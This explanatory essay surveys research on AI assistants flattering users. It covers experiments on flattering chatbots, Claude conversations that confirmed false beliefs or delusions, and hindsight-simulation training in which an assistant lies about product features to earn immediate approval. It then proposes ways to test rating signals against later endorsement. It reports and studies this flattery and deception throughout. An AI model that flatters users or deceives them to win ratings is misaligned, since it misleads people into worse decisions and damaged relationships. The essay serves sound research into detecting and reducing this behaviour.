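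With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement. With the flattering one they achieved 5%, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly 17 to 72 percentage points, so the flattering chatbot was clearly worse, but how much worse is uncertain. Students asked the two chatbots a similar number of questions based on misconceptions. The difference came from the flattering chatbot's replies, which led students to try to fix problems that didn't exist. Students followed unhelpful advice in 47% of interactions with the flattering chatbot and 3% with the corrective one.

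Yet students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. In interviews, 17 of the 24 noticed no difference related to flattery. In this case, thumbs-up ratings would have favoured neither assistant, so they would not have revealed that one was worse.

The experiment probably exaggerates the gap between the chatbots, because the corrective one had unusual help. A separate model that knew the planted errors told both chatbots which of the student's beliefs were wrong. An ordinary assistant has to find such errors itself and will sometimes fail. The students were also beginners, who are least able to spot bad advice. Those who used chatbots more in daily life seemed to be harmed less by the flattery.

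### Where validation helps

Three of the four teams studied flattery where it was most likely to do harm. Cheng's imagined disputes were based on cases where a community had blamed the poster, Ibrahim's topics involved doubtful choices, and Bo's students were working on errors they often misunderstood. The results therefore show some harms of unwarranted agreement, but they can't show the benefits of siding with someone who is in the right, such as a person who blames themselves for a quarrel they didn't cause. In Cheng's live chat, the critical assistant had instructions to tell such a person that they were wrong.

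Warmth and agreement can also be separated. In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues gave some participants a friendly, informal version of a verdict and others a neutral, machine-like version of the same verdict. The tone had no detectable effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. A warm assistant can evidently deliver an unwelcome verdict without weakening its effect, so a company that wants to reduce the harm of flattery need not make its assistant less friendly, and doing so would probably not help.

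Some people want comfort more than information, and for them feeling understood is part of the outcome they want. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal problem, the flattering assistant scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising the person's strengths. It did no better or worse on practical information. People who feel understood by other people tend to have greater humility and stronger relationships, but the three-week experiment found neither benefit from the flattering assistant.

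Criticism can also have drawbacks. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, participants became less confident in their opinion in 14% of conversations with the accurate version, compared with 4% for the ordinary one. On a contested question, this might be healthy doubt or needless discouragement, and the data don't show which. Two of Bo's students said a friendly tone made them more comfortable asking questions, while others had learned to treat an agreeable tone as a sign of an unreliable answer.

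Preferences are split in a similar way. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of assistant, unlabelled, and choose one to continue with. About 55% chose the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. People who preferred the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Both groups cited useful advice as their reason about equally often. An average approval score therefore hides a sizeable minority who would give up some comfort for a second opinion.

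### Who decided what counted as a good outcome

None of these experiments measured later endorsement, meaning whether people thought the help was good once they knew its consequences. In each, the researchers instead chose an outcome they had reason to consider better or worse.

| Experiment | Effect of flattery on approval | Outcome measured | Basis for calling it good or bad | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
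| Cheng and colleagues, three experiments | higher | willingness to make amends | researchers' view, backed by Reddit verdicts in the imagined disputes | opposite directions |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | higher | satisfaction with social contact | participants' reports about their own lives | opposite directions, small effect |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | higher | humility, well-being, time with others | researchers' view and participants' reports | approval moved alone |
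| Naveed and Fain | higher than for the accurate version | quality of emails | scoring guide applied by a language model | approval moved alone, in a different group of people |
| Bo and colleagues | no clear difference | success in repairing a program | test score | outcome worsened alone |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation | not the focus | blame and perspective-taking in conflicts | researchers' view | no measurable harm |

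Cheng's outcome is the furthest from later endorsement. A person who never apologised might regret it a year later or be glad of it, and we can't learn which from a rating taken minutes after the chat. Following up would have been awkward because the researchers rightly told participants at the end that the assistant's stance had been assigned by chance, which would have influenced any later judgement of the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues were better placed, since they surveyed the same people for three weeks and asked whether they had acted on the advice, but their reported results don't include a question about whether it had turned out well.

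In the study by Bo and colleagues, students could see their program's scores as they worked, so they knew something about the consequences by the time they filled in the survey. They rated both versions of the chatbot similarly, but rated their program's improvement significantly higher after using the corrective version. With 24 students and eight survey questions, this is only a hint, but it suggests that asking users about the result can reveal harm that asking about the assistant misses.

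Even students who knew their results did not always hold the chatbot responsible. One who had done worse with the flattering version blamed their own irrelevant or uninformed questions. A user whose business fails after an assistant praised the plan could also mistakenly blame themselves and still endorse the advice.

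## Claude conversations and delayed ratings: asking after the consequences are known

In rare cases, people return to a conversation with an assistant to report what happened when they followed its advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for these reports in conversations with Anthropic's Claude and examined how users had rated those conversations. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic.

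### How the study classified conversations

The researchers asked whether a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion, on a scale from none to severe.

| Type | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude supports a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or gives invented information |
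| Value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude who is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Flattery by itself counted only as mild, but flattering agreement was the most common way Claude distorted beliefs in the moderate and severe cases.

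The data were 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for their potential for distortion. Where that potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. To protect privacy, the researchers studied summaries of groups of similar conversations.

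Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Signs of actual distortion were even rarer. The model found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and for actions in 0.018% (about 270), and found none for value judgements. In one group of these conversations, people had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude wrote, and later expressed regret with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In another, people had come to believe in conspiracies, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound,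 since someone who regrets following advice may never tell the assistant.

#### How far to trust the model's labels

More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human rating. That is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The result is little evidence that Opus can separate mild from moderate cases, which the study's analysis of user ratings depends on.

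Small errors also matter a great deal for rare events. If the model wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe distortion of beliefs, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The model probably also misses some real cases, because a Claude model that accepts a doubtful claim in conversation may accept it again when reading the transcript. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

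### How users rated these conversations

To study the ratings, the researchers classified more than 500,000 other conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up in each category with the share across all rated conversations.

| Conversations | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, each of the three types | above average |
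| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | above average |
| Signs that the user had accepted a value judgement that wasn't their own | well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | well below average |

Approval ratings are much lower once people have acted on bad advice, but this is partly because the model used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases. Someone who sent Claude's message to a former partner and was happy with the reply would not be counted. The result shows that some users withdraw their approval after seeing the consequences, but not how often people who follow such advice come to regret it. The figure for value judgements is probably also based on few conversations, since the model found no such case among the 1.5 million.

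The high approval for false beliefs is more worrying. Here the model could count acting on the belief as a sign of distortion, whether or not the person regretted it. Most of these users still held the belief, even though it had already led to financial loss, isolation or legal trouble for some of them.

The above-average ratings for mere potential are harder to interpret. People often click thumbs-down because an assistant has misunderstood them or made an error. In most of the flagged conversations, Claude had given users the verdict or script they asked for, so these conversations could score above average even if users didn't especially enjoy being agreed with. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so differences in topic probably don't explain it, but Claude's success can also vary within a topic. Some flagged conversations may have deserved their thumbs-up,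 such as those where Claude correctly called a partner abusive. People who choose to rate may also differ from those who don't, as with YouTube's surveys.

#### What follows for training

Sharma and colleagues infer that training on such ratings could encourage distortion, though they add that people may simply have a lasting wish to defer to an assistant. The abstract describes the ratings as "possibly suggesting" a tension between short-term preferences and long-term empowerment. The lay summary of *Who's in Charge?* for the machine-learning conference ICML describes them as "revealing" this tension, a stronger claim than a comparison without random assignment can support.

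The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite distortion, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose the best. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of distorting ones. So the preference model did not strongly favour distorting answers, but it did not reliably screen them out either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers sometimes gave different labels to answers that had no apparent difference.

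### Showing the rater what happened next

A company can simulate the consequences of advice and show them to the rater instead of waiting for users to come back. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *RLHS* and call it reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They observe that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences the prediction.

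Let *s* be the true state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and *z* the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(*s*, *z*) is the benefit the user can expect from acting on *z* when the truth is *s*. Then

immediate value = average of EU(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from the user's own beliefs, which depend on *z*

hindsight value = average of EU(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from a separate model of the world that has not seen the conversation

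Suppose a suitable television is worth +1 to the user, an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. The assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, and the user is 95% sure that this is true. The immediate value of the lie is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which is higher than the 0 from an honest answer that leads the user to buy nothing. If the world model's estimate of the chance of 8K is 30%, the hindsight value of the lie is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, which is lower than the value of the honest answer.

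Liang and colleagues argue that the world model need not be accurate, because the assistant can't influence the model's errors. That removes the reward for making users overconfident, but a lie can still earn a reward if the world model is inaccurate enough. If the model wrongly put the chance of 8K at 80%, the lie would earn +0.60.

The training works as follows:

1. A simulated shopper, who can't see the products' features, asks the assistant for advice.
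2. The shopper decides which of three products to buy, if any.
3. The world model produces the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the shopper needed.
4. A judge compares two such conversations, each with its outcome, and picks the better one.
5. The assistant learns from these choices, as in ordinary training on human preferences.

Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, the world model and the judge. The researchers scored each decision 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

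In one set of simulations, training on immediate ratings produced nearly perfect satisfaction (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1) but an average decision score of −0.71. Training on ratings given after the simulated outcomes were known lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the decision score to 0.18. The decision score was still 0.12 when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, which it did less accurately.

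#### The experiment with 200 people

Two hundred people then took part in similar shopping tasks. Half talked to an assistant trained on immediate ratings and half to one trained with hindsight. Everyone rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

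| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' ratings differed clearly the second time but not the first, when the gap of 0.05 was well within chance for groups of this size. A company that ran an A/B test on the first ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest version.

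This is good evidence that a later rating can expose a lie when someone shows the user the truth. It is less informative about advice on careers or relationships, because the task took about five minutes, the researchers gave participants their requirement, and the outcome was a plain fact. Real people also took no part in the training. The simulated judge agreed with the majority of human raters in all ten scenarios the researchers checked, but ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%.

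Hindsight training also had little effect on flattery in a test outside shopping. On a standard measure of how much a model's answers change with the user's stated preferences, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the version trained with hindsight scored 0.667.

#### What hindsight about one product leaves out

One failure reported in the paper shows a limit of the method. A shopper needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $950 and $770 both had them, but the assistant trained with hindsight named only the $950 one, and the shopper bought it. The racks were adjustable, as promised, so learning the outcome gave the shopper no reason to complain about paying $180 too much.

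Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight, because the rater learns only about the product they bought. They also trained with full information about all the options, which would have revealed the cheaper dishwasher. Outside a simulation, users usually see only how their own choice turned out.

The paper also proves that ratings approach the ideal as the rater sees further ahead. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and a discount factor γ, a rater who looks only *N* steps ahead can misjudge the difference between two assistants by at most γ^(*N*+1) / (1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, the error is at most 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty, compared with a maximum total value of 10. The proof assumes that raters see what happened and tend to prefer what is better for them, so it doesn't cover a rater who still misreads events.

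### Asking people to think about the longer term

An easier alternative is to ask people immediately, but about a longer-term goal. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues tried this in *LLMs as Oracles* (September 2026). They studied people who ask an assistant to settle a personal question, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", instead of asking what might make such criticism fair.

The researchers trained several models to give less directive answers and asked 200 crowdworkers to compare these with the ordinary ones. The workers' immediate preference was for the directive answers, but they chose the less directive ones when asked which would help them "develop their own interpretation".

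The result shows that the wording of a comparison can change which reply wins, so a company that collects only immediate preferences will train its assistant towards giving verdicts. But the wording of the longer-term question nearly determines the answer, because a reply that withholds a verdict obviously leaves the user more to work out. The result doesn't show that people would be better off with the less directive reply, or happier with it a month later. Someone who has to answer a job offer tonight may reasonably want a recommendation.

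Another part of the study came closer to a delayed judgement. Fifty-two people donated their chat histories, about 141,000 messages going back as far as December 2022, and received an analysis of how they had used assistants. Afterwards, 25 said they used AI about as much as they wanted, 23 said they used it more than they would like, and 4 said they used it less than they would like. Asked what they would change, 19 said they wanted to rely less on assistants for verdicts and decisions. Asked how an assistant should answer personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and help in thinking, 22 leaned towards help in thinking, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do.

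These people were judging their own habits over years, with evidence in front of them, but they were judging a pattern of use, not whether any particular advice had worked. The analysis may also have influenced them, since it described directive use as "Tell me what to think or do", which few people would be proud of. Only 52 of the 139 people who qualified completed the study.

The donated histories also showed that people remember their use of assistants poorly. Only 12 of the 52 people had correctly named the role in which they used assistants most. People asked months later whether an assistant's advice was good may therefore rate the assistant's general reputation instead, unless the survey reminds them what the advice was.

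### When a misled user still approves

The main objection to using later endorsement as a standard is that people can remain misled. Strictly, later endorsement requires users to know the consequences, and they may not learn them even with time. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs had often already acted on them, yet most still believed them.

How much this matters depends on how many misled users discover the truth. In an invented example, two versions of an assistant respond to weak business plans. One gives an honest critique, and 60% of users later endorse it. The other gives empty praise, which is later endorsed by 90% of the users who never find out it was wrong and 10% of those who do.

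| Praised users who discover the truth | Later endorsement of praise | Later endorsement of critique |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 60% |
| 37.5% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 82% | 60% |

If fewer than 37.5% discover the truth, the later ratings favour flattery, as thumbs-up ratings do. A randomised comparison would not correct this, because the flattering version itself causes the false belief.

A delayed rating can undervalue honest advice that prevents a loss. Someone who abandons a bad investment after a warning never sees the money they would have lost, and may remember only the discouragement.

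Later ratings work best when the user can see the outcome, compare it with what the assistant said, and form a reasonable idea of what would have happened otherwise. Examples include a television that lacks the promised resolution, code that fails, and a message that the sender soon recognises as out of character. Waiting helps much less when the assistant has also shaped how the user interprets events. If it has persuaded someone that their colleagues are plotting against them, that person will treat both unfriendly and friendly remarks at work as further proof.

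Some evidence suggests that flattering assistants encourage this dependence. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed messages from the three-week experiment with flattering, neutral and challenging assistants. Requests to the flattering assistant for verdicts, decisions or scripts became more common over the three weeks, mainly because people increasingly asked it to interpret themselves and others. Overall, such requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering assistant, 4.4% to the neutral one and 5.5% to the challenging one, so flattery is not the only cause.

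When a satisfied user is wrong about facts, other evidence can show it. A bank statement can show that an investment lost money, and an investigation can show that nobody was spying. Changes in values are harder to judge. Suppose someone asks an assistant about their marriage every day for a year, adopts its view of what a good partner owes them, leaves, and is glad. They may have understood their own needs better, or they may have taken on the assistant's standards. Sharma and colleagues would count only the second as a distortion, but without regret the record may not show which happened. An outsider who declared the person's new values inauthentic would be substituting another judgement for the person's own, which is the harm the researchers set out to measure.

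## How an assistant builder could test approval signals against later endorsement

To test whether a thumbs-up predicts later endorsement, an assistant builder can randomly assign users to a plain or a flattering version of the assistant, record their reactions, and ask them weeks later how the help turned out.

A trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute comes close to this test. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the control group. Those who said they had followed it rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't.

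The difference was just as large in the control group, who had talked about hobbies, and the personal advice scored no better overall. Without that group, the difference would have looked like the result of good advice. A favourable later verdict can partly reflect the kind of person who acts on advice, so the builder needs a randomised comparison. The trial varied safety instructions, how actionable the advice was, and personalisation, but not flattery.

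The design below is an illustration that combines methods from published studies. Its figures come from the invented business-plan example.

### The outcome and the early signals

The outcome is a user's answer to a short survey about one specific conversation. A question might read, "On 3 March you asked for comments on your wedding speech. Knowing how it went, was the help good?" The survey links to the conversation because people remember their use of assistants poorly. Questions about what happened come before questions about the assistant, since Bo's students seemed to judge their results more accurately than they judged the chatbot. Users can also answer "too early to say", because they may know within a day whether some code runs but not for months whether a café makes money.

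If someone can check how the advice turned out, the builder also records the outcome, such as whether the code passed its tests or a complaint led to a refund. These records help identify users who still endorse bad advice because nothing has shown them it was bad.

The early signals are cheap to collect, but each has at least two readings.

| Early signal | Favourable reading | Unfavourable reading |
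|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The answer helped | The answer flattered |
| Correction | The user is refining a useful draft | The answer was wrong |
| Repeated request | The user wants more of something good | The first answer failed |
| Return visit | The help was worth coming back for | The user has become dependent |

A small group of volunteers could show which reading is more common. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) asked people to write down, while they chatted, why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. The assistant couldn't see these notes. Explicit approval made up 69% to 76% of the reactions in every topic, so private reactions are mostly favourable too and can't replace the later survey.

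### Varying flattery and nothing else

An assistant builder could start from the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which compared flattering and neutral assistants that used the same model and the same instructions on tone and format. The flattering assistant's advice was still more self-focused and less considerate of others, so the trial can't separate the effect of praise from the effect of different advice.

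To keep the substance fixed, the assistant could first list the strengths and faults of a user's draft and the changes it recommends. It would then write the reply from that list, and a separate check would confirm that every point had survived. The maker would compare three versions:

- A plain reply that covers the whole list
- The same reply with praise added
- A reply that praises the draft and leaves out its faults, like the flattering version in the business-plan example

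The second version shows what praise does by itself, and the third shows what happens when praise replaces criticism.

All three versions should take equally long and appear on screen in the same way. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), users judged the same answers more harshly when they appeared all at once than when they appeared gradually. If only the plain version went through an extra editing step and then appeared in one block, it could get worse ratings for reasons unrelated to flattery.

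Because the third version deliberately withholds criticism, the maker should limit it to volunteers and low-stakes requests, and explain the experiment to participants after the survey. It could also screen replies with a classifier trained on professionals' judgements, as Luettgau and colleagues did. Without the classifier, 22 of their 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

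### Whether a thumbs-up means the same in each version

If thumbs-up is a valid surrogate, users who click it should be equally likely to endorse the answer later, whichever version they had. In the business-plan example, 70% of users who click thumbs-up later endorse the answer under the old version, but about 57% do under the flattering one, so thumbs-up isn't a valid surrogate there.

The number of survey replies needed from thumbs-up users of each version is

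*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.246) / 0.133² ≈ 200.

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two endorsement rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Raising that chance to 90% would require about 270 replies per version.

That is far fewer than the nearly 40,000 per version needed to detect the one-point fall in endorsement across all users. But the smaller test answers a narrower question. Suppose praise only adds clicks, and the 10% of users who click because of it later endorse the answer at 40%, as they would have done anyway. The endorsement rate among thumbs-up users is then

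(0.20 × 70% + 0.10 × 40%) / 0.30 = 60%.

The gap is still ten points, although nobody is worse off. A gap among users who clicked thumbs-up shows that a thumbs-up has become a weaker sign of later endorsement. To show that flattery did harm, the builder has to compare everyone assigned to each version, including those who never clicked.

The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that ratings can become less informative in this way. Higher immediate ratings went with better purchases among people who used the assistant trained with hindsight, but the correlation was not significant among those whose assistant was trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). A significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the two correlations differ, but this pattern would be expected if training on ratings makes them less informative.

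### What a second signal would have to do

A second signal could fix the index if it distinguished users the assistant had flattered from users it had helped. Suppose the signal is whether a user returns with the same problem within two weeks. Among users who gave the old version a thumbs-up, 20% return, and 30% of them later endorse the answer. Of the 80% who don't return, 80% later endorse it. The overall endorsement rate is therefore still 70%.

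Flattery in the new version leads another 10% of all users to click, but only 30% of those additional users later endorse the answer. The table shows what the improved index would predict, assuming everyone else behaves as before.

| Flattered users who bring the problem back | Predicted endorsement among them | Predicted endorsement, all users |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 50% |
| 20%, as among helped users | 70% | 49% |
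| 50% | 55% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 40% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% | 45% |

Actual endorsement falls from 46% with the old version to 45% with the new one. The index predicts a fall only if more than 80% of flattered users bring the problem back, four times the rate among helped users. It is fully correct only if all flattered users do.

Few signals from inside a conversation are likely to be that good, because someone who believes the praise has no reason to correct the assistant or ask again. If flattered users brought problems back less often than helped users, adding the second signal would make the index worse than thumbs-up alone, as the first row shows. A task result is more promising, because an investor turns down a weak plan whether or not its author believed the praise.

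The maker would have to repeat the test for each combination of signals, checking that users with the same combination endorse answers equally often in all three versions. Training the assistant on the improved index might teach it to discourage people from bringing problems back, so the maker would also need the defences against gaming that recommenders use.

### Return visits

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but people also return for other reasons. In *Worth the Wait?*, long waits made users less likely to keep asking questions but had no detectable net effect on their votes for answers, so continued use and approval can depend on different things.

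Continued use can also be a warning sign. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots in a few months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. An engagement metric would count those conversations as successes. The correlation doesn't show that the romantic messages prolonged them, because someone already absorbed in a chatbot may both invite such messages and keep talking.

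The same problem affects studies of well-being. OpenAI reports that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes in its research with MIT, but says this correlation is not causal. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), the updated report on the four-week trial found no significant effects of the assigned kinds of chatbot use. The researchers had not randomised how much people used the chatbot, and lonely people may use it more.

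Some return visits are ambiguous even when their cause is clear. After a week of asking chatbots for advice, participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) were more comfortable asking the chatbot than asking a friend, by 0.62 standard deviations, adjusting for their comfort at the start. They may have found help with something too embarrassing to tell a friend, or begun to avoid a conversation they needed to have.

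The maker should therefore record return visits without rewarding them directly. It can use the later survey to set their weight in the index, which could be negative. Ideally, it would separate visits where users bring a new task from visits where they seek reassurance about an old one, because a single weight averages the two. If the flattering versions raise return visits and lower later endorsement, the maker will know that return visits are a poor guide to this kind of change.

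### Users who never answer

If 2% of users respond, as on the video platforms, the maker has to invite about 10,000 users who gave a thumbs-up for each version to get 200 replies per version. A large company can do that. The greater problem is that the 98% who don't respond may have had different experiences from those who do.

Recruited volunteers respond much more often. Luettgau and colleagues heard back from about 95% of their participants after two to three weeks. Fewer people respond after longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, and 439 of them (37%) answered again about a year later, for a payment of $10.

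The builder can calculate how much the missing follow-up responses could matter by assuming the worst case for the finding. In that case, among users who gave a thumbs-up but didn't respond to the follow-up, all those who had the old version would have rejected the assistant's answer, and all those who had the flattering version would have endorsed it.

| Response rate | Old version, lowest possible endorsement | Flattering version, highest possible endorsement |
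|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66.5% | 58.8% |
| 84% | 58.8% | 63.6% |
| 37% | 25.9% | 84.0% |

If 95% of users respond, the old version stays ahead even in the worst case, ignoring sampling error. At 84%, about the share that completed all 12 sessions in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the worst case reverses the result. The break-even response rate is 88%. Non-response is unlikely to be this unfavourable in practice, but below 88% the conclusion depends on an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

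A panel of volunteers is therefore a better place to start than the public app. If 20% of them click thumbs-up with the old version and 30% with the flattering one, and 95% answer the survey, about 870 people per version would be enough to detect the 13-point gap. A two-version test would then be smaller than the British trial. The maker would still have to check the result on ordinary users, who choose their own tasks and aren't paid to take part.

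People who stop using the assistant are especially easy to miss. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments include too many very active users and may contain none who were inactive during the test. A survey inside the app can't reach someone who left after bad advice, so the builder should email invitations to a random sample of everyone assigned to the experiment. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limitation in one of its surveys, whose respondents were active Claude users willing to answer questions and may therefore have been more likely to report productivity gains.

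#### Burden and privacy

People give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort and social downsides, according to research that *Feedback by Design* (2026) draws on. A reasonable limit would be to ask each user two questions about one conversation every few months. Asking more often would yield more data per person but probably drive away the least patient users, who may also be the least satisfied.

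The survey also requires the maker to keep a person linked to a conversation and its consequences for weeks or months. The maker can reduce the privacy risk by leaving the conversation in the user's account and storing only the assistant's version, the early signals and the survey answer. But people may delete the conversations they most regret, and these would be missing from the results. Anderson and colleagues argue that follow-ups should be opt-in and collect as little as possible. That protects users but increases non-response, because only people who are willing to opt in take part.

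Outside researchers could do some of the analysis. In a pilot in April and May 2026, Anthropic ran studies for groups at Stanford and Oxford on about 250,000 Claude conversations each, after its legal and privacy teams reviewed the plans. A study of later endorsement would be more sensitive, because it would also include what happened in people's lives.

### Why a version for each user needs far more data

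Testing whether a single user's thumbs-up predicts their later endorsement would require about 200 later verdicts from that person on each of two versions of the assistant. At one survey a week, collecting them would take nearly eight years, and both the assistant and the user would change in that time.

Even comparing two groups takes a lot of data. To test whether flattery distorts thumbs-up ratings more in one half of its users than in the other, the maker needs about 1,600 replies in all to detect a 13-point difference between the two gaps, compared with 400 for the overall gap. This is because each half supplies only half the data and the errors in both gaps add up. Partial pooling can reduce the number, but it makes estimates for unusual users less accurate.

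Personalisation may also increase the flattery that the maker is trying to detect. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study of two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a language model. Over long conversations, personalisation features often made the model more agreeable or more likely to mirror the user's views. A maker that keeps long records to personalise its assistant should therefore test whether those records raise thumbs-up ratings without raising later endorsement.

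### What an assistant should optimise for

OpenAI says it cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about clicks or time spent, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also expects that people will subscribe long term if ChatGPT helps them. A good answer can serve both aims by bringing someone back with a new problem, but the aims conflict when a good answer means the person no longer needs the assistant, or when a flattering one brings them back for more. OpenAI says it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but the post describes no method and reports no results.

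Other work by the laboratories covers parts of the problem. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), by OpenAI and MIT, combined ChatGPT usage data with a randomised trial. The research also included survey responses from more than 4,000 users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Anthropic (2026) says in its June Economic Index report that it had "lacked visibility" into Claude's impact outside user sessions, and that it launched a survey in April about people's work and expectations. To test whether a thumbs-up predicts later endorsement, a company would also have to ask users about a particular answer and link their reply to the rating that answer received.

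Anderson and colleagues go further by proposing an optional well-being mode, though they would still use immediate preferences for tasks such as coding and summarising. They would first use follow-ups to evaluate the assistant, and would train it on them only after the follow-ups had been validated. They also propose a model that predicts a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part. This model is a surrogate index, so it needs the same tests as thumbs-up ratings.

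Anderson and colleagues also answer the objection that such a mode would be paternalistic. Users would choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them, and could always overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels could still steer people. The general well-being scales they suggest may not be sensitive enough. Neither personal advice in the British trial nor flattery in the three-week trial made a lasting difference to well-being. A user's judgment of one specific answer is a narrower outcome, but an effect on it would be easier to detect.

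A different view is that written principles should limit what an assistant learns from approval. Anderson and colleagues partly agree, since they want training to set explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation. For example, a rule could forbid the assistant from calling a plan strong after finding a serious fault in it, however many thumbs-up the praise would earn. YouTube already does something similar by letting evaluators' judgements of accuracy override viewers' satisfaction with news videos.

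Such a rule works before any consequences are known, and it protects users who would never discover that the assistant had misled them. Later endorsement is weakest in those cases. But someone has to decide which agreement is unjustified, and a strict rule could produce an assistant that finds fault with good plans. The later survey could reveal that mistake, because people whose plans succeeded would say the criticism had been wrong. A builder could use written rules to prevent known kinds of flattery, and later endorsement to check whether the remaining honest answers are good.
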